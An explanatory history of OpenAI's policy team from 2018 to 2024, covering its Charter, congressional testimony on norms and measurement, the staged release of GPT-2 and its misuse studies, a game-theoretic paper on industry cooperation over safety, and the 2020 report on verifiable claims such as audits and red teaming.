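# The OpenAI policy team's strategy for safer AI development: publication norms, measurement and cooperation, 2018 to 2024

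## The strategy in 2018: norms first, and a government able to measure AI

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. From 2018 it had a small policy team that tried to influence how the whole field, including OpenAI, develops AI. The team wanted AI developers to share publication norms, meaning common expectations about which research results, code and models to release, when and to whom. It wanted governments to measure AI by systematically tracking what AI systems can do, where people use them and what effects they have. It also wanted developers to make safety claims that outsiders could check, and to cooperate enough to prevent a race to the bottom, in which companies cut safety work to keep up with competitors. The last team to carry on this work inside OpenAI broke up in October 2024.

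A theory of change is an account of how an organisation expects its actions to lead, step by step, to the result it wants. The policy team is not known to have written its own down in a founding document, so any version is a reconstruction from OpenAI's Charter, testimony to Congress, a long report on malicious uses of AI and a handful of interviews. The people behind these texts had different audiences in mind, and some did not yet work at OpenAI.

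### The people

Of the team's members, outsiders were most likely to meet Jack Clark, a former journalist. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), host Tyler Cowen mentioned Clark's background in the humanities and job as a reporter at Bloomberg. Clark was OpenAI's Strategy and Communications Director in April 2018 and its policy director by early 2019. Miles Brundage came from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre concerned with very large risks. Brundage reports starting as a research scientist on the policy team in 2018 and later becoming head of policy research. Amanda Askell, a philosopher, also did research. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, was a senior policy adviser from 2018 to 2023.

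Brundage was still at Oxford when the report on malicious uses appeared in February 2018, and an interviewer still introduced him as an Oxford fellow in late April. So the strategy of that spring was largely Clark's, together with ideas that Brundage would soon bring to OpenAI.

### The Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. The Charter applied to the whole organisation, of which the policy team was one small part, but it is the closest thing to a statement of the team's purpose. It gave OpenAI's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system does not have to be conscious or resemble a human mind to count as AGI. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if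 its work helped somebody else build it safely.

The Charter's most unusual commitment, the assist pledge, follows from that concession. If a value-aligned and safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for safety precautions, and a leader with no close rival can take that time. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and suggested, as a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

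OpenAI did not say who would estimate a rival's chance of success or decide whether the rival was "value-aligned". The chance of success would be hard to estimate from the outside, because the rival may have good reason to keep its progress quiet. The pledge would also remove only OpenAI from the competition, so if three or four laboratories were near the goal, the leader would still have pursuers.

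In 2018 OpenAI also said that it published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this, while sharing work on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The statement was notable from a laboratory with "open" in its name, and it came ten months before GPT-2, the language model with which the team first tried publishing less for these reasons.

The Charter states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", but gives no argument for this. The reasoning is probably that people who build the most advanced systems see the problems first, and that other developers and officials have more reason to listen to them. But a laboratory at the cutting edge is also another competitor, and each advance it makes gives the others a reason to hurry. OpenAI feared a race late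 in AI development, yet proposed to stay near the front until then. Its safeguard was the assist pledge, which would take effect only very late. Whether staying near the front makes sense depends on how much influence over safety it brings and how much it speeds everybody up, and nobody had measured either.

### Norms before law

On 18 April 2018 Clark testified before the House of Representatives' subcommittee on information technology, at the third hearing in a series on AI, and attached the Charter. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) applied the Charter's reasoning to a country. He argued that the right policies would let the United States lead in AI, and that leading would let it coordinate the world's response. The testimony covered three subjects: the workforce, ethical norms and measurement. On the workforce, Clark asked for more funded doctoral places and more retraining.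 The policy team's strategy concerned the other two subjects.

Clark first described how quickly AI was progressing. In 2012 a neural network, a program that learns from examples, could name the objects in a widely studied set of images about 85 percent of the time. About five years later the figure was around 98 percent, which was better than people managed. Since 2014, new techniques had brought fake images, audio and video close to photographic quality. Much of the technology behind these advances was in the public domain and ran on ordinary computer hardware.

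AI that can diagnose a tumour from an X-ray can also help somebody build a system to surveil or target individuals. Because such capabilities are software, spread widely, run on standard machines and are developed all over the world, Clark thought that traditional control regimes did not seem to apply. Inspecting reactors and stopping shipments does not prevent people from copying files. He therefore wanted to change developers' behaviour first. He wanted them to think twice before releasing anything that others could trivially turn to harm, and to examine their own work with an "adversary mindset", as a prospective attacker would. Once developers had settled on conventions, legislators could use them as "templates for law", and Congress would have less need to regulate in a hurry after something had gone wrong.

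Clark took the dual-use argument, that the same technology serves good and harmful ends, from a report published two months earlier. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) developed the argument from a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Three of its 26 authors, Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI. The report covered only deliberate misuse, and only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. Brundage and colleagues argued that AI is dual-use in the same sense as human intelligence. A drone that delivers parcels can be much like one that delivers explosives, and a program that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders.

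They added two points that Clark's shorter version depends on. AI is scalable, so it can remove the labour that keeps some attacks rare. Spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors a deceptive message to one victim, takes skilled research into that victim's life. If AI automates that research, more people can attempt the fraud against far more targets. AI also spreads quickly. Other researchers reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks, and authors often published their code with their papers.

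Brundage and colleagues made no firm proposals about publication. They asked whether researchers in sensitive areas should assess the risks before they publish, whether a central provider could let customers use a system without handing over its technical details, and whether developers could share some results only with organisations that met standards of security and ethics. They stressed the benefits of openness and wanted any limits to respect them. Their model was computer security, where people who find a flaw often withhold the details until the developers have had a chance to fix it. In Y Combinator's *A.I. Policy and Public Perception* (2018), an interview from that April, Brundage applied this model to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool an AI system such as the one steering a driverless car. AI researchers had not yet seriously discussed whether to disclose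 those responsibly. The comparison works well for the car, since the manufacturer can fix it, but less well for a program that writes convincing fake news, because no company can fix readers' susceptibility to it.

A more basic difficulty is that Clark's premise counts against norms as well as law. If AI spreads too easily for governments to contain, one developer's restraint will not contain it for long either. Brundage and colleagues conceded that limiting diffusion would probably be hard, but restraint might still delay it, and they had a recent example. In late 2017 people began using face-swapping software to put celebrities into pornographic videos, which became known as deepfakes. Reddit and other websites cracked down on the technique, without fully succeeding. Brundage and colleagues thought it likely that the crackdown had slowed the spread somewhat, at least among less sophisticated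 users. They had not measured the effect, however, and the example involved websites rather than researchers.

Clark was more confident, telling Congress that norms were known to work. As evidence, Clark cited research showing that AI systems exhibited biases, which had usually led operators to make substantive changes without any binding law. The success was real, but bias was an easy case because correcting it gives the operator a better product. A developer who withholds a result, by contrast, gives up the credit for it, possibly to a rival a month later. Restraint in publishing is therefore a collective action problem, in which all developers would gain if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Clark's only answer to this problem in 2018 was to ask Congress for more dialogue between AI researchers, legislators and agencies, and to offer to help run a workshop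 in Washington on malicious uses. Clark also wanted the government to adopt the norms in its own use of AI, in areas such as health care and law enforcement.

### The case for measurement

The requests on measurement were more concrete. Clark helped produce the AI Index, a Stanford project that gathers data on AI progress, and had found that much of the basic data did not exist or was inaccessible. Companies developing self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret as proprietary information. Robotics researchers had no standard environments for testing their machines. There was little information, by state or country, about where governments and businesses were deploying AI, and little coordinated evaluation of whether AI was ready for fields like health care.

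Policymakers in this condition had to work with forecasts that disagreed on whether AI would destroy more jobs than it created. Clark reported that for the year 2020, the World Economic Forum expected AI to destroy around 7 million jobs worldwide and create 2 million, while the consultancy Gartner expected it to destroy 1.8 million and create 2.3 million.

Clark made several proposals:

- Agencies should run more competitions, as the Pentagon's research agency DARPA had done in 2016 with its Cyber Grand Challenge. Clark suggested drone navigation, robot manufacturing and the safety and predictability of AI systems as subjects.
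- Congress should fund long-term measurement and perhaps make one agency the lead. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which already worked on standards and metrics for AI, was the logical candidate.
- Congress might revive the Office of Technology Assessment, a body that produced more than 700 reports on technology for the government between 1972 and 1995.

If only the manufacturer knows how often its car fails, an official deciding whether to allow it on the road can only accept the manufacturer's figure or do without one. An official with an independent test can compare manufacturers on the same task, notice inflated claims, and see improvement coming before a company announces it. Running the test also requires staff who understand the technology, and Clark expected such people to write better policy. Clark, who represented an AI laboratory, told the subcommittee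 that however well-meaning the witnesses were, there was no better way to guarantee a correct view "than by learning about it yourself".

Clark's proposals would not have filled every gap in the data. The car companies hid their figures, and neither a competition nor a better-funded NIST would have required them to disclose them. Clark did not ask Congress for a power to demand data. Competitions also speed up the technology they measure, which Clark presented as an advantage. Clark supported measurement longer than any other part of the programme. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted that Clark still supported it in June 2024, while urging great caution about giving governments other powers over AI.

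### Translators, and one set of policies for near and distant risks

Until the government could learn about AI for itself, someone had to explain it to officials. Clark described this job in February 2019 in *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up...*, an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Clark said technology companies usually send a lobbyist or former politician who knows how to talk about policy and consults an engineer. The engineer does not know how Washington or Brussels works, the lobbyist does not know where the technology is heading, and both stay poorly informed. Clark tried to do both jobs, telling officials what the technology was and where it might go over the next four to five years. Clark found that policy people plan over roughly that period but rarely hear a coherent technical account of it. This work took up perhaps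 half of Clark's time. Brundage and Askell mostly produced the underlying ideas and occasionally met officials.

It was a sensible remedy for two problems that Brundage and colleagues had identified a year earlier. Legislators lacked technical understanding, and researchers avoided discussing misuse because they feared damaging their field's reputation. But a translator employed by a laboratory is still a company source, however candid, and measurement was supposed to end officials' dependence on such sources.

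Brundage argued that near and distant AI risks were connected, which gave the team a reason to speak to Congress about deepfakes even though OpenAI's Charter was about AGI. Many people in the field thought that those worried about present harms, such as unfair algorithms, were competing for money and attention with those worried about AGI. Brundage told Y Combinator in 2018 that the two groups had more in common than they thought. Some of the same ways of governing AI might serve both, and work on the nearer problems could set precedents, build expertise in governments and create links with policymakers that would be useful later. By the 80,000 Hours interview, Brundage was calling the distinction "super overblown" and admitted having helped to spread it. Brundage argued that near and distant risks raised similar questions about publication, the role of government and collective action problems.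 They plausibly involved the same actors, and perhaps the same measures, such as connections between laboratories and the management of computing power.

The strategy depends largely on AI developing gradually enough for habits and institutions to grow along with it. Brundage thought the evidence increasingly pointed to gradual progress, with AI mattering more each year. If AGI arrived suddenly, a publication norm that developers had practised on fake videos might be of little help.

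### How the four aims fit together

In the spring of 2018, the aim of making safety claims checkable was barely visible in the team's strategy. It began with a remark near the end of Clark's testimony that it should become easier and more acceptable for companies to commit publicly to standards. Over the next two years the team developed this idea and its reasoning about competition. In the resulting strategy, developers agree on norms because law cannot yet do the job. Each will keep to the norms only if it believes its rivals do, and a promise alone is weak evidence of that. Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* in October 2024 that people assume others will cut corners and cannot tell what is really going on. Developers therefore need to make claims that others can check. Once they can check one another, cooperation is less risky and the norms have a better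 chance of surviving competition. Officials who measure AI for themselves can then see whether developers are following the norms, and know enough to turn the good ones into law.

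## 2019: GPT-2 as a test of publication norms

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that continues text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages, and it could write a page or more of coherent prose on subjects it had not been specially trained to write about.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but declined to release the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. It also withheld the training code and data. It released a technical paper, some code for generating text and a model with less than a tenth of the parameters. OpenAI said it withheld the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. Even on familiar subjects such as Brexit,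 only about half of the full model's samples were reasonable.

The full model became public nine months later, after two intermediate steps.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Large set of sample outputs, simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | Template agreement for sharing models, first version of a report on the release |
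| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Stronger detector, updated report |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.

Staged release means publishing a model in steps, smaller versions first, while watching for misuse. In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months and did not use the term. Shevlane points out in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence* that the policy looked like a partial release until OpenAI updated its post in May. The team's report later described the staging as if OpenAI had chosen it from the start.

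### Limiting misuse and setting a precedent

One aim was to make GPT-2 itself harder to misuse. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded on the day of the announcement, Brundage stressed that a trained system is easy to copy and that GPT-2 wrote at a superhuman rate and scale. OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. It expected only to limit how many organisations would do so at first and to give the field more time for discussion.

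The team also wanted AI developers to get used to weighing misuse openly before they publish. Citing the expectation in its Charter that it would publish less, OpenAI called its decision an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and hoped other developers would treat it as a case study. Brundage told 80,000 Hours that laboratories had held back models and code before. OpenAI's approach was new because the company explicitly gave misuse as its reason and explained this in public to start a debate and establish a norm.

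Clark compared OpenAI to a lawnmower manufacturer that knows its mower sometimes drips oil on the lawn. Most manufacturers would not open their press campaign with the leak, but OpenAI opened its own with GPT-2's flaws. It hypothesised that journalists thought such flaws got too little coverage and that publicising them might lead to a better discussion. Askell defended the approach as honest, arguing that if a developer explains its intentions and reasoning, people who disagree can at least see how it reached its decision.

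The two aims conflicted, because setting a precedent required publicity, from which potential abusers could learn what the technology can do. OpenAI monitored online forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns, and found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which it attributed to press coverage of its own announcement.

### What OpenAI learned in nine months

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark, Askell and colleagues, 2019) reports the results. OpenAI had given four outside research groups access to the larger models, under legal agreements that took a long time to negotiate.

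Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain studied whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In an early round, Kreps and McCain picked the model's most readable continuations of a New York Times article. Readers found the picks from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 percent of the time. They found those from the two larger versions credible around 75 percent of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for the real article.

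A second round, written up in October, removed the human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of three versions of GPT-2, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The mean scores were 6.07 for the version with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for 774 million and 6.91 for 1.5 billion. The smallest version scored significantly lower than the other two, but the difference between those two was not statistically significant. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away. Some suspected fake news, but none suggested that the story had no human author.

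OpenAI cited the small rise in credibility between the 774-million-parameter version and the full model as a reason to release the full model. That was a fair argument about the added risk, but the larger rise had come with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had released two months before Kreps and McCain wrote up this round. A developer who compares each stage only with the one before can reach a high level of risk by small steps.

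Detection worked moderately well. OpenAI's simplest detector, which used the frequency of words and word pairs, was right 88 percent of the time for the smallest model and 74 percent for the largest, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A stronger detector, built on a separate language model, reached about 95 percent on the largest. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9 to 99.99 percent. The gap matters because people write most online text, and a 95 percent detector that erred equally often on human and machine text would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human posts. Short texts were harder to classify, and accuracy passed 90 percent only at roughly 70 words.

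Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested one possible abuse of GPT-2 by fine-tuning it on four collections of extremist writing. Each model soon produced text with the vocabulary and themes of its source. In a small test, an existing detector missed most of this output. But it very rarely flagged human writing, so flags on even one or two percent of a single network's posts would be grounds for suspicion. The other two partners were the University of Oregon, which was studying bias, and the University of Texas at Austin, which was studying how to detect output from fine-tuned versions.

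Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone had carried them out. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. These findings are decent evidence about amateurs but much weaker for anyone else. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-backed groups had the most means to misuse GPT-2 and were the hardest to observe. Several governments had already experimented with the model.

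No finding stopped OpenAI from releasing a version of GPT-2. In August it wrote that a partner's results, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its release plans, but it set no threshold for changing them. The Middlebury group then showed that extremists could use the model, and OpenAI released the full version because it had not seen them using it. That decision may have been right, but without a threshold it is hard to tell how much the evidence influenced the schedule.

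### Objections in 2019

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative. Many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract headlines. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, Mark Riedl called the work good but complained that withholding the model inflated its importance and prevented replication. Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science. OpenAI had made matters worse by letting selected news outlets try a demonstration version, as Nolan (2025) recalled in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*.

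OpenAI had sought attention, as Clark's lawnmower comparison shows. It is harder to establish whether it wanted that attention for the debate or for itself, and both may be true. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The critics' complaint that GPT-2 was nothing special also sits awkwardly with their complaint that withholding it hurt science, since science lost little by waiting if the model was unremarkable.

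The objection about open science had more substance. Researchers thought they were well placed to study the model's risks, but Shevlane found that OpenAI chose containment when it conflicted with their access. Four partners and a set of sample outputs were a limited substitute for that access. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, presented an experimental argument for release. It introduced Grover, a news-writing model whose largest version matched GPT-2 in size. Given 5,000 Grover articles to learn from, the best other detectors distinguished Grover's articles from human-written news with 73 percent accuracy, while Grover itself, adapted as a detector, reached 92 percent. Zellers and colleagues concluded that defenders need strong generators, and planned to publish theirs.

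Solaiman and colleagues replied that released models also help attackers and that any detector can be evaded. They had also found that a model unable to generate text detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 of similar capacity did. If that holds generally, defenders need samples from a generator more than the generator itself, and OpenAI had published samples in May.

Critics were right that outsiders could reproduce the model. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could. OpenAI had claimed only to be gaining time, but how much it gained depended on people it did not control, many of whom would not tell it what they were doing. Solaiman and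 colleagues therefore recommended better communication between laboratories, frameworks for weighing risks, and easier ways to share models with outside researchers.

By November others had released larger language models, so holding back GPT-2 offered little protection. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

### Did other laboratories follow?

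For a few months it looked as if other developers might follow OpenAI's example. The Grover team held back its larger versions at first and gave some researchers early access. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, kept some of its own private. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a version of its model about the size of the GPT-2 then public. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and other organisations, hosted a discussion of publication norms with OpenAI in March 2019 and began a joint project on them in June. Solaiman and colleagues reported that Salesforce had tried an early version of the project's process when it decided to publish its language model CTRL.

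In 2019 the team counted Grover and CTRL as signs that its norm was spreading. In *Import AI 375* (2024), an issue of his newsletter, Clark instead listed both models, along with the Brown copy, as products of a counter-reaction by people who saw OpenAI break a norm and wanted to correct it. Both readings can be partly right, since a laboratory may build a rival model in response to GPT-2 and still release it carefully. But the imitators are weaker evidence of a new norm than they seemed in 2019.

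Staged release did not become standard, although the habit of considering misuse before release survived. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report, proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access during a staged release, partly because researchers afraid of losing access might soften their findings. When Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, somebody leaked the model 12 days after the first stage, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) concludes that the industry came to prefer testing models, adding safeguards and then releasing them.

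### The dispute over what GPT-2 showed

Clark's 2024 essay is the most detailed self-criticism by a member of the team. Clark wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list did occur, but mostly years later, with much better models, and with less effect than the team had feared. The most disruptive use so far, producing low-quality text for money, was not on the list. Clark thought the team had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, although few groups had OpenAI's skill. Misuse grew once simple interfaces let everyone else use the technology. The team had studied fake news, but it had also warned about impersonation without running an experiment to support that warning.

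Clark drew two further lessons that are less convincing. The first was that an ordinary release would have led to fewer copies of GPT-2. That may be true, but only because everybody would have had the original. The second was that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls as fast as GPT-2's did. Clark put the price of training it at up to $100,000 in 2019 and about $500 in 2024. This is a good argument against trying to contain a model permanently, but OpenAI had only delayed GPT-2 for nine months.

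In March 2025 OpenAI explained its approach to GPT-2 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, so developers could prepare only by practising on weak systems, treating them with "outsized caution". It now expected a continuous series of ever more useful systems and had therefore adopted iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems to users and learning from their use.

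Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, objected publicly, as Nolan reported. Brundage called the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step. Brundage also wrote that none of the caution rested on a belief in sudden AGI. The record from 2019 favours Brundage on this point, since OpenAI's announcement dealt with spam and fake news, and Brundage already thought gradual progress was more likely.

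"100% consistent" is still too strong, because OpenAI announced no further stages until May. OpenAI has also used "iterative deployment" both for publishing a model's parameters, which cannot be undone, and for serving a model from its own computers, where it can cut off access. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, defended the delay by arguing that the point of the method is to test a model while one can still turn it off. With GPT-2, OpenAI could do this only for the versions it had not yet published.

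In April 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly agreed with each account. In *Our principles*, he called the concern about GPT-2 "obviously in retrospect" misplaced, but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

The forecast was right about the kinds of misuse, but it was years too early and too pessimistic about the damage. The caution should be judged by what OpenAI could know in February 2019. Its model had beaten the previous records on seven of eight language tests without special training for any of them. OpenAI did not know how soon other laboratories would publish something similar, and it had little evidence about how people would abuse such a model. It could end a delay at any time but could not undo a release. A delay of some months was reasonable in that position and placed a real but modest burden on researchers, though the public alarm was stronger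 than the evidence justified.

Brundage worried more about the burden of proof in OpenAI's 2025 account. A developer that needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it withholds anything will usually release. Withholding every model that could conceivably do harm is no better, because that would include almost any new model. Anthropic had much firmer grounds for withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 than OpenAI had with GPT-2. The Decoder noted that Anthropic's model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system.

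## 2019 and 2020: cooperation between companies and claims that can be checked

When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-2, it acted alone and hoped that others would follow. Five months later, in July 2019, three of the team's members examined why competitors would do so. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argued that competition could lead AI companies to spend less on safety than they would like, and looked for conditions under which they would maintain that spending.

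### Why companies might spend too little on safety

Companies in most industries have commercial reasons to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous ones, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues thought all these pressures were weaker for AI. Customers cannot inspect a neural network, and even its developer may fail to predict how it will go wrong. A regulator who cannot measure the risk may be too strict or too lax.

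Much of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. If a court buys a biased program to assess defendants before trial, the defendants suffer rather than the court. Other harms, such as a loss of trust in online sources, are too diffuse to blame on one company. A catastrophe could cost more than any company or insurer can pay, and once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has little extra financial reason to avoid a much larger one. Regulation could correct some of these problems, but regulators would need to understand the technology in detail, and AI companies can move to countries with looser rules.

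Competition makes matters worse if coming first is worth more than coming second. A company that moves money from safety testing to development improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals', which gives them a reason to do the same. If they all do, the result is a race to the bottom on safety, in which their relative positions stay roughly the same but their systems become riskier. Drug companies also gain from getting to market early, but Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason they do not race in this way is that regulation, liability and customers have raised the "bottom" to a tolerable level.

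The argument assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, which Askell and colleagues admitted AI might not have. Latecomers can use the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait to see what regulators demand, and some economists think these benefits often outweigh those of being first. The paper is therefore an analysis of pessimistic scenarios rather than a forecast. Its argument applies even if the race has no end, because companies constantly trying to stay ahead of each other have the same reason to hurry.

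Askell and colleagues defined cooperation narrowly, as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. A company that falls below that level defects. Responsible development includes testing a system, assessing its social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon it. Two companies can cooperate in this sense and still compete for customers, staff and research results.

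### A game between two companies

Askell and colleagues called the race to the bottom on safety a collective action problem, like restraint in publishing. Their definition required only that each party do better by defecting given what it expects the others to do, while an older definition required that it do better by defecting whatever the others did. Under their definition, distrust alone can create the problem, even between companies that would both rather cooperate.

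They modelled it as a game in which each of two companies either cooperates or defects. One company's payoffs are:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | *a* | *b* |
| Company defects | *c* | *d* |

If the company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it does better by cooperating when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Askell and colleagues derived five factors that favour cooperation:

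- High trust means a higher *p*.
- Shared upside means a higher *a*, so both gain more from cooperating.
- Low exposure means a higher *b*, so a company loses less if it cooperates alone.
- Low advantage means a lower *c*, so a company gains less by exploiting a rival's cooperation.
- Shared downside means a lower *d*, so both suffer more if neither cooperates.

(One footnote in the paper swaps *b* and *c*, but the inequality requires the order given here.)

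With the invented values *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 8 and *d* = 4, the inequality becomes 10*p* > 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so the company cooperates only if *p* is above 2/3. A company that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to cooperate will defect. If the rival reasons in the same way, both get 4 when they could have had 10. Raising *b* to 2 lowers the threshold to 1/2. Raising *a* to 12, lowering *c* to 6 or lowering *d* to 2 would each have the same effect.

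Trust is not always enough to make companies cooperate. If *c* is 12 and *b* is 0, *p* would have to be above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a company certain that its rival will cooperate would defect, because defecting yields 12 and cooperating yields 10. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round the only way to make cooperation rational is to change the payoffs, for example by fining companies that neglect safety.

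*Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI's summary of the paper, gives examples from other industries. When the European Union required lead-free solder in electronics, manufacturers that complied had little to fear from a competitor that did not, because the competitor could not sell its products there (low exposure). A company that departs from the USB standard gains little, because its connector fits few other devices (low advantage). After the Three Mile Island accident damaged the whole nuclear industry, American operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants (shared downside).

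Two of these examples depend on a government. The solder rule was law, and Askell and colleagues noted that the nuclear institute has an agreement with the federal regulator, which can impose sanctions. They contrasted it with the chemical industry's voluntary programme, Responsible Care, which lacks such backing and is generally considered less successful. This dependence on government fits poorly with a strategy that relied on norms because law was not ready.

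Repeated play improves the prospects for cooperation. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, the rival cooperates until the company defects and never does so again. By defecting, the company gains 2 points once but loses 6 in every later round. Cooperating is better for the company as long as the chance of another round is always above one in four. Askell and colleagues therefore thought that single-round games make the problem look harder than it is. But they warned that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single round, since a company that pulls far enough ahead need not fear retaliation. Like the team's hopes for norms, the case for cooperation depends heavily on gradual progress.

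Askell and colleagues acknowledged that their model simplifies in several ways. Real companies can invest more or less in safety instead of choosing between two options, and they may neglect it without deciding to. The model also assumes that each company knows exactly what the other has done. This assumption matters most, because a company cannot trust or punish a rival if it cannot see what the rival has done.

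The paper ends with four strategies:

- Correct false beliefs, such as the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do.
- Work together on shared problems, such as benchmarks and data for safety research.
- Open more of AI development to oversight, for instance by explaining decisions about releases, as OpenAI had with GPT-2.
- Reward high safety standards and penalise low ones, through praise, money, law or early access to new computing hardware.

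If the payoff for defecting really is 12, correcting companies' beliefs will not help. Companies would have to make safety cheaper through joint research, or somebody would have to penalize neglecting it.

### Ten ways to make claims checkable

The team had already begun to work on oversight by April 2019, when it helped bring together researchers from companies, universities and civil society for a workshop in San Francisco. The workshop led a year later to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by 59 people at 30 organisations. The report noted that more than 80 AI organisations had published principles, but outsiders could rarely tell whether the organisations followed them. Airline passengers, by comparison, rely on laws, inspections and institutions rather than the manufacturer's advertising about safety.

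Brundage and colleagues defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can bring evidence and arguments to bear on how likely it is to be true. It need not be possible to prove the claim with certainty, but it must be precise. A promise to act in society's interests is too vague to test, whereas a statement that a developer ran certain tests before release is not. They made ten recommendations:

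| Group | Mechanism | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | A coalition should set up a task force on how to conduct and fund audits |
| | Red teaming | Developers should run exercises to find risks and share their methods |
| | Bounties | Developers should try paying outsiders who report bias and safety flaws |
| | Incident sharing | Developers should tell others more about harmful or unexpected behaviour |
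| Software | Audit trails | Standards bodies should set requirements for logs in safety-critical uses |
| | Interpretability | Developers and funders should support research into how AI systems work inside, with a view to audits |
| | Privacy | Developers should share privacy-protecting tools and test them against common standards |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips |
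| | Compute measurement | At least one laboratory should measure one project's computing power in great detail |
| | Academic computing | Governments should fund computing power for academics who check industry's claims |

Developers have good reasons to protect trade secrets, personal data and models that people could misuse, but they can also use these reasons as an excuse to avoid questions. A third-party auditor can examine the confidential material and report whether the developer's claims are accurate, without making the material public. The auditor might check how the developer tested a system for safety, how well the system protects privacy, or where the data and labour behind it came from.

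Brundage and colleagues described several ways to organise audits, from an independent body with government-backed powers to punish, to private expert organisations, to internal audits with some results made public. Private auditors could be paid for through a "regulatory market", an idea Clark and Hadfield had developed, in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and private organisations compete to provide the detailed oversight. In 2020 the field had no established techniques for auditing AI, so the paper recommended only a task force.

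An auditor also has to be honest. Brundage and colleagues pointed to financial accounting, where companies prefer auditors with good reputations. Reputation is a weaker safeguard if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, because a strict auditor may lose the client. Brundage and colleagues also considered licensing, but doubted whether it would suit such a varied field.

In red teaming, people look for flaws in a plan, organisation or system by thinking and acting like an attacker. Computer security firms had long done this, and several AI laboratories had started, but few had the necessary expertise. Brundage and colleagues suggested a community of red teamers drawn from many organisations. Its members could recognise attacks that work on several companies' systems, and small developers could share the cost. Brundage and colleagues also saw a danger that everyone would adopt the same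 methods and miss the same flaws.

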